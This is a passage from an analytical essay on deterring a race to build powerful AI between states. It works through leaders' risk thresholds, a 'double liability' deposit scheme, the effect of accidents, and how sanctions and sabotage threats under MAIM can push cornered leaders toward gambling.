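Harsher punishment affects the risk-neutral leader in the table much more than the risk-acceptant one. Suppose rivals still stop 90% of attempts, but failure now means death and is worth 0. The risk-neutral leader's threshold falls from 45% to zero. The risk-acceptant leader's falls only from 92% to 90%, because the position that punishment would take away was already worth almost nothing to that leader.

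Punishing a state by damaging its AI industry may fail for a similar reason. Mueller compares a state that is behind in AI to a chess player who would happily lose a rook to take the opponent's queen. If both countries' AI projects are ruined, the one that was behind may be satisfied. Attacks on other targets would hurt more, but rivals might doubt that anyone would carry out such a threat and risk a wider war.

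Tan's other proposal is financial liability. A developer would have to deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying its AI, and would lose the money if it deployed without a safety certificate. Only the first to deploy would bear this cost, so it does not cancel out as the shared damage does. If the damage to each side is 1,000, a deposit of 2,000 would make a state wait until the AI was worth 2,020 rather than 20. At 2,020, deployment benefits the two states taken together. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

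Under the formula behind the rule, the developer forfeits the deposit only if control is lost, whereas under the scheme the developer forfeits it for any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 1,000 is enough in the example. The scheme also suits overconfident leaders better, because they would ignore a penalty that depended on a failure they did not expect.

Tan acknowledges that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and that a leader might willingly forfeit a smaller sum for supremacy. Smaller deposits could still restrain companies under a government's authority. A great power is under no such authority, and if it gained supremacy, it could force the custodian to return the money.

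### Belief in the danger

Tan disagrees with the common expectation that a serious but survivable AI accident would frighten governments into cooperating, because in his model the damage from a catastrophe does not affect the choice between leading and following. An accident might even speed up the race if each side concluded that its rival had been careless. If it instead convinced both sides that their chance of keeping control was 10% rather than 50%, the minimum value at which they would deploy would rise only from 20 to 100.

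This pessimism assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. An accident might persuade each government that the other was now willing to stop, if they investigated it together. They would need to set up a channel for sharing evidence before any accident happened, because afterwards each might suspect the other of causing it.

Evidence and assurance work better together. Proof that the risk is 60% will not stop a leader who would accept 90%, unless assurance has first lowered that threshold to 40%. Alexander George and Richard Smoke thought that threats could work well on leaders who could not calculate their risks, if someone convinced them that the risks were calculable and intolerably high. They considered threats less promising against leaders who already knew that the risks were high, as Japan's did in 1941.

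Delaney recommends AI safety research regardless of one's view of MAIM. If a leader would build anyway, cutting the risk from 50% to 30% is plainly good. But a leader who accepts risks only up to 40% would build at 30% and not at 50%, so the research could lead a cautious government to build. This is a reason to combine safety research with deterrence and inspections, not to give up the research.

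### When threats produce the gamble

The main difficulty with deterrence is that threats can corner a leader and make them willing to accept more risk. Suppose a comfortable leader values holding back at 0.6 and would accept a 40% risk of catastrophe. A rival then applies sanctions, cuts off chips and prepares sabotage that would stop half of all attempts to build the technology. A leader whose attempt is stopped would be left at 0.2. If the pressure also lowers the value of holding back to 0.3, the leader would accept a risk of up to 60%. At a 50% risk, this leader would have held back before the pressure but will now try to build the technology.

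If the same rival imposed sanctions only on leaders who attempted the project, holding back would still be worth 0.6 and this leader would accept no risk. The threat of sabotage is the same in both cases, but in the earlier case the leader suffers whether or not the project goes ahead. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

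Wildeford and Delaney describe an American alternative to MAIM that would carry this danger. The United States would threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protect them against attack, and make their progress hard to judge. They call the strategy risky but note that it keeps a decisive American victory possible. That possibility gives a rival reason to be desperate, and secrecy about American progress would encourage the rival to assume the worst.

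MAIM can also corner leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardens its project and rejects demands for transparency gives others ample confirmation of its belligerence. But a frightened government would also harden its project, and Mazarr recommends doing so to prevent war. A rival that mistook this for aggression might attack a state that only wanted to protect itself. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also warn that whichever side finished first could prevent the other from attacking, which gives a threatened state a reason to hurry.

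Secret sabotage communicates very little to the leader it targets, who may blame the wrong country or a faulty machine and cannot know what concession would prevent the next attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, since the project stops either way. But they also say that early, limited attacks can communicate where a red line lies, which is hard to do anonymously.

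Threatening harsh treatment after a failed attempt can discourage a leader from trying, but carrying out the threat can make a second attempt more reckless. A leader left with a payoff of 0.05 would accept up to a 95% risk in a later, unopposed attempt, whereas one left with 0.5 would accept up to 50%. A state could reduce this danger by offering to lift its penalties gradually as the defeated leader allowed inspections.

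### Fitting the policy to the leader

George thought no general theory could predict how a particular opponent would respond, so he urged governments to model each one's values, constraints and attitude to risk. He also advised them to demand only what was essential, so that the opponent had less reason to resist, and to combine threats with assurances and rewards. Whether to begin with threats depended on the case. He believed Kennedy had to begin with them in the Cuban missile crisis to prove his resolve, and could offer concessions only afterwards. Beginning with threats would probably be a mistake with a leader who already expects an attack, as Castro did.

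Two leaders with the same threshold can need opposite treatment. The leader in the first table valued holding back at 0.1 out of fear. A dominance-seeking leader might give it the same value because a secure share of power seems hardly worth having. Suppose this leader values the promised security at only 0.15 and lenient treatment after a failed attempt at 0.12. The policy that completely deterred the frightened leader then leaves a threshold of 58%, which is worse than the 45% from denial alone. Keeping the assurance but leaving the value of a failed attempt at 0.05 would deter both leaders, though there would be little margin for error with the dominance-seeking one, and a leader who failed might make a more desperate second attempt.

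A government unsure which kind of leader it faces can test each policy against both models, as Davis and Arquilla proposed. It can also learn from the rival's reactions. George and Smoke found that deterrence usually failed in stages, which gave the defender time to respond but also showed the challenger which tactics worked. They observed that challengers often "design around" a threat by doing something it does not cover. A leader forbidden to run one large training project might split it into several smaller ones, so inspectors would need to monitor total computing power as well as the largest site.

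Acting early is also better. George thought it was harder to make opponents undo something than to make them stop, and Levy explains this with prospect theory. A leader who gives up a finished AI system suffers a loss, whereas one who agrees to a limit before a training run begins only forgoes a gain. A deadline can also help at that stage, since George found that coercion was more likely to succeed when the opponent felt time was short. When the system is almost finished, a deadline may instead prompt the leader to release it.

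George and Smoke accepted that some leaders' goals and appetite for risk made them undeterrable. Levy names Hitler as the classic example. Rewards would not satisfy such a leader, and threats would only affect when the leader acted. Rivals would have to stop the AI project itself and keep it stopped for as long as the leader stayed in power.
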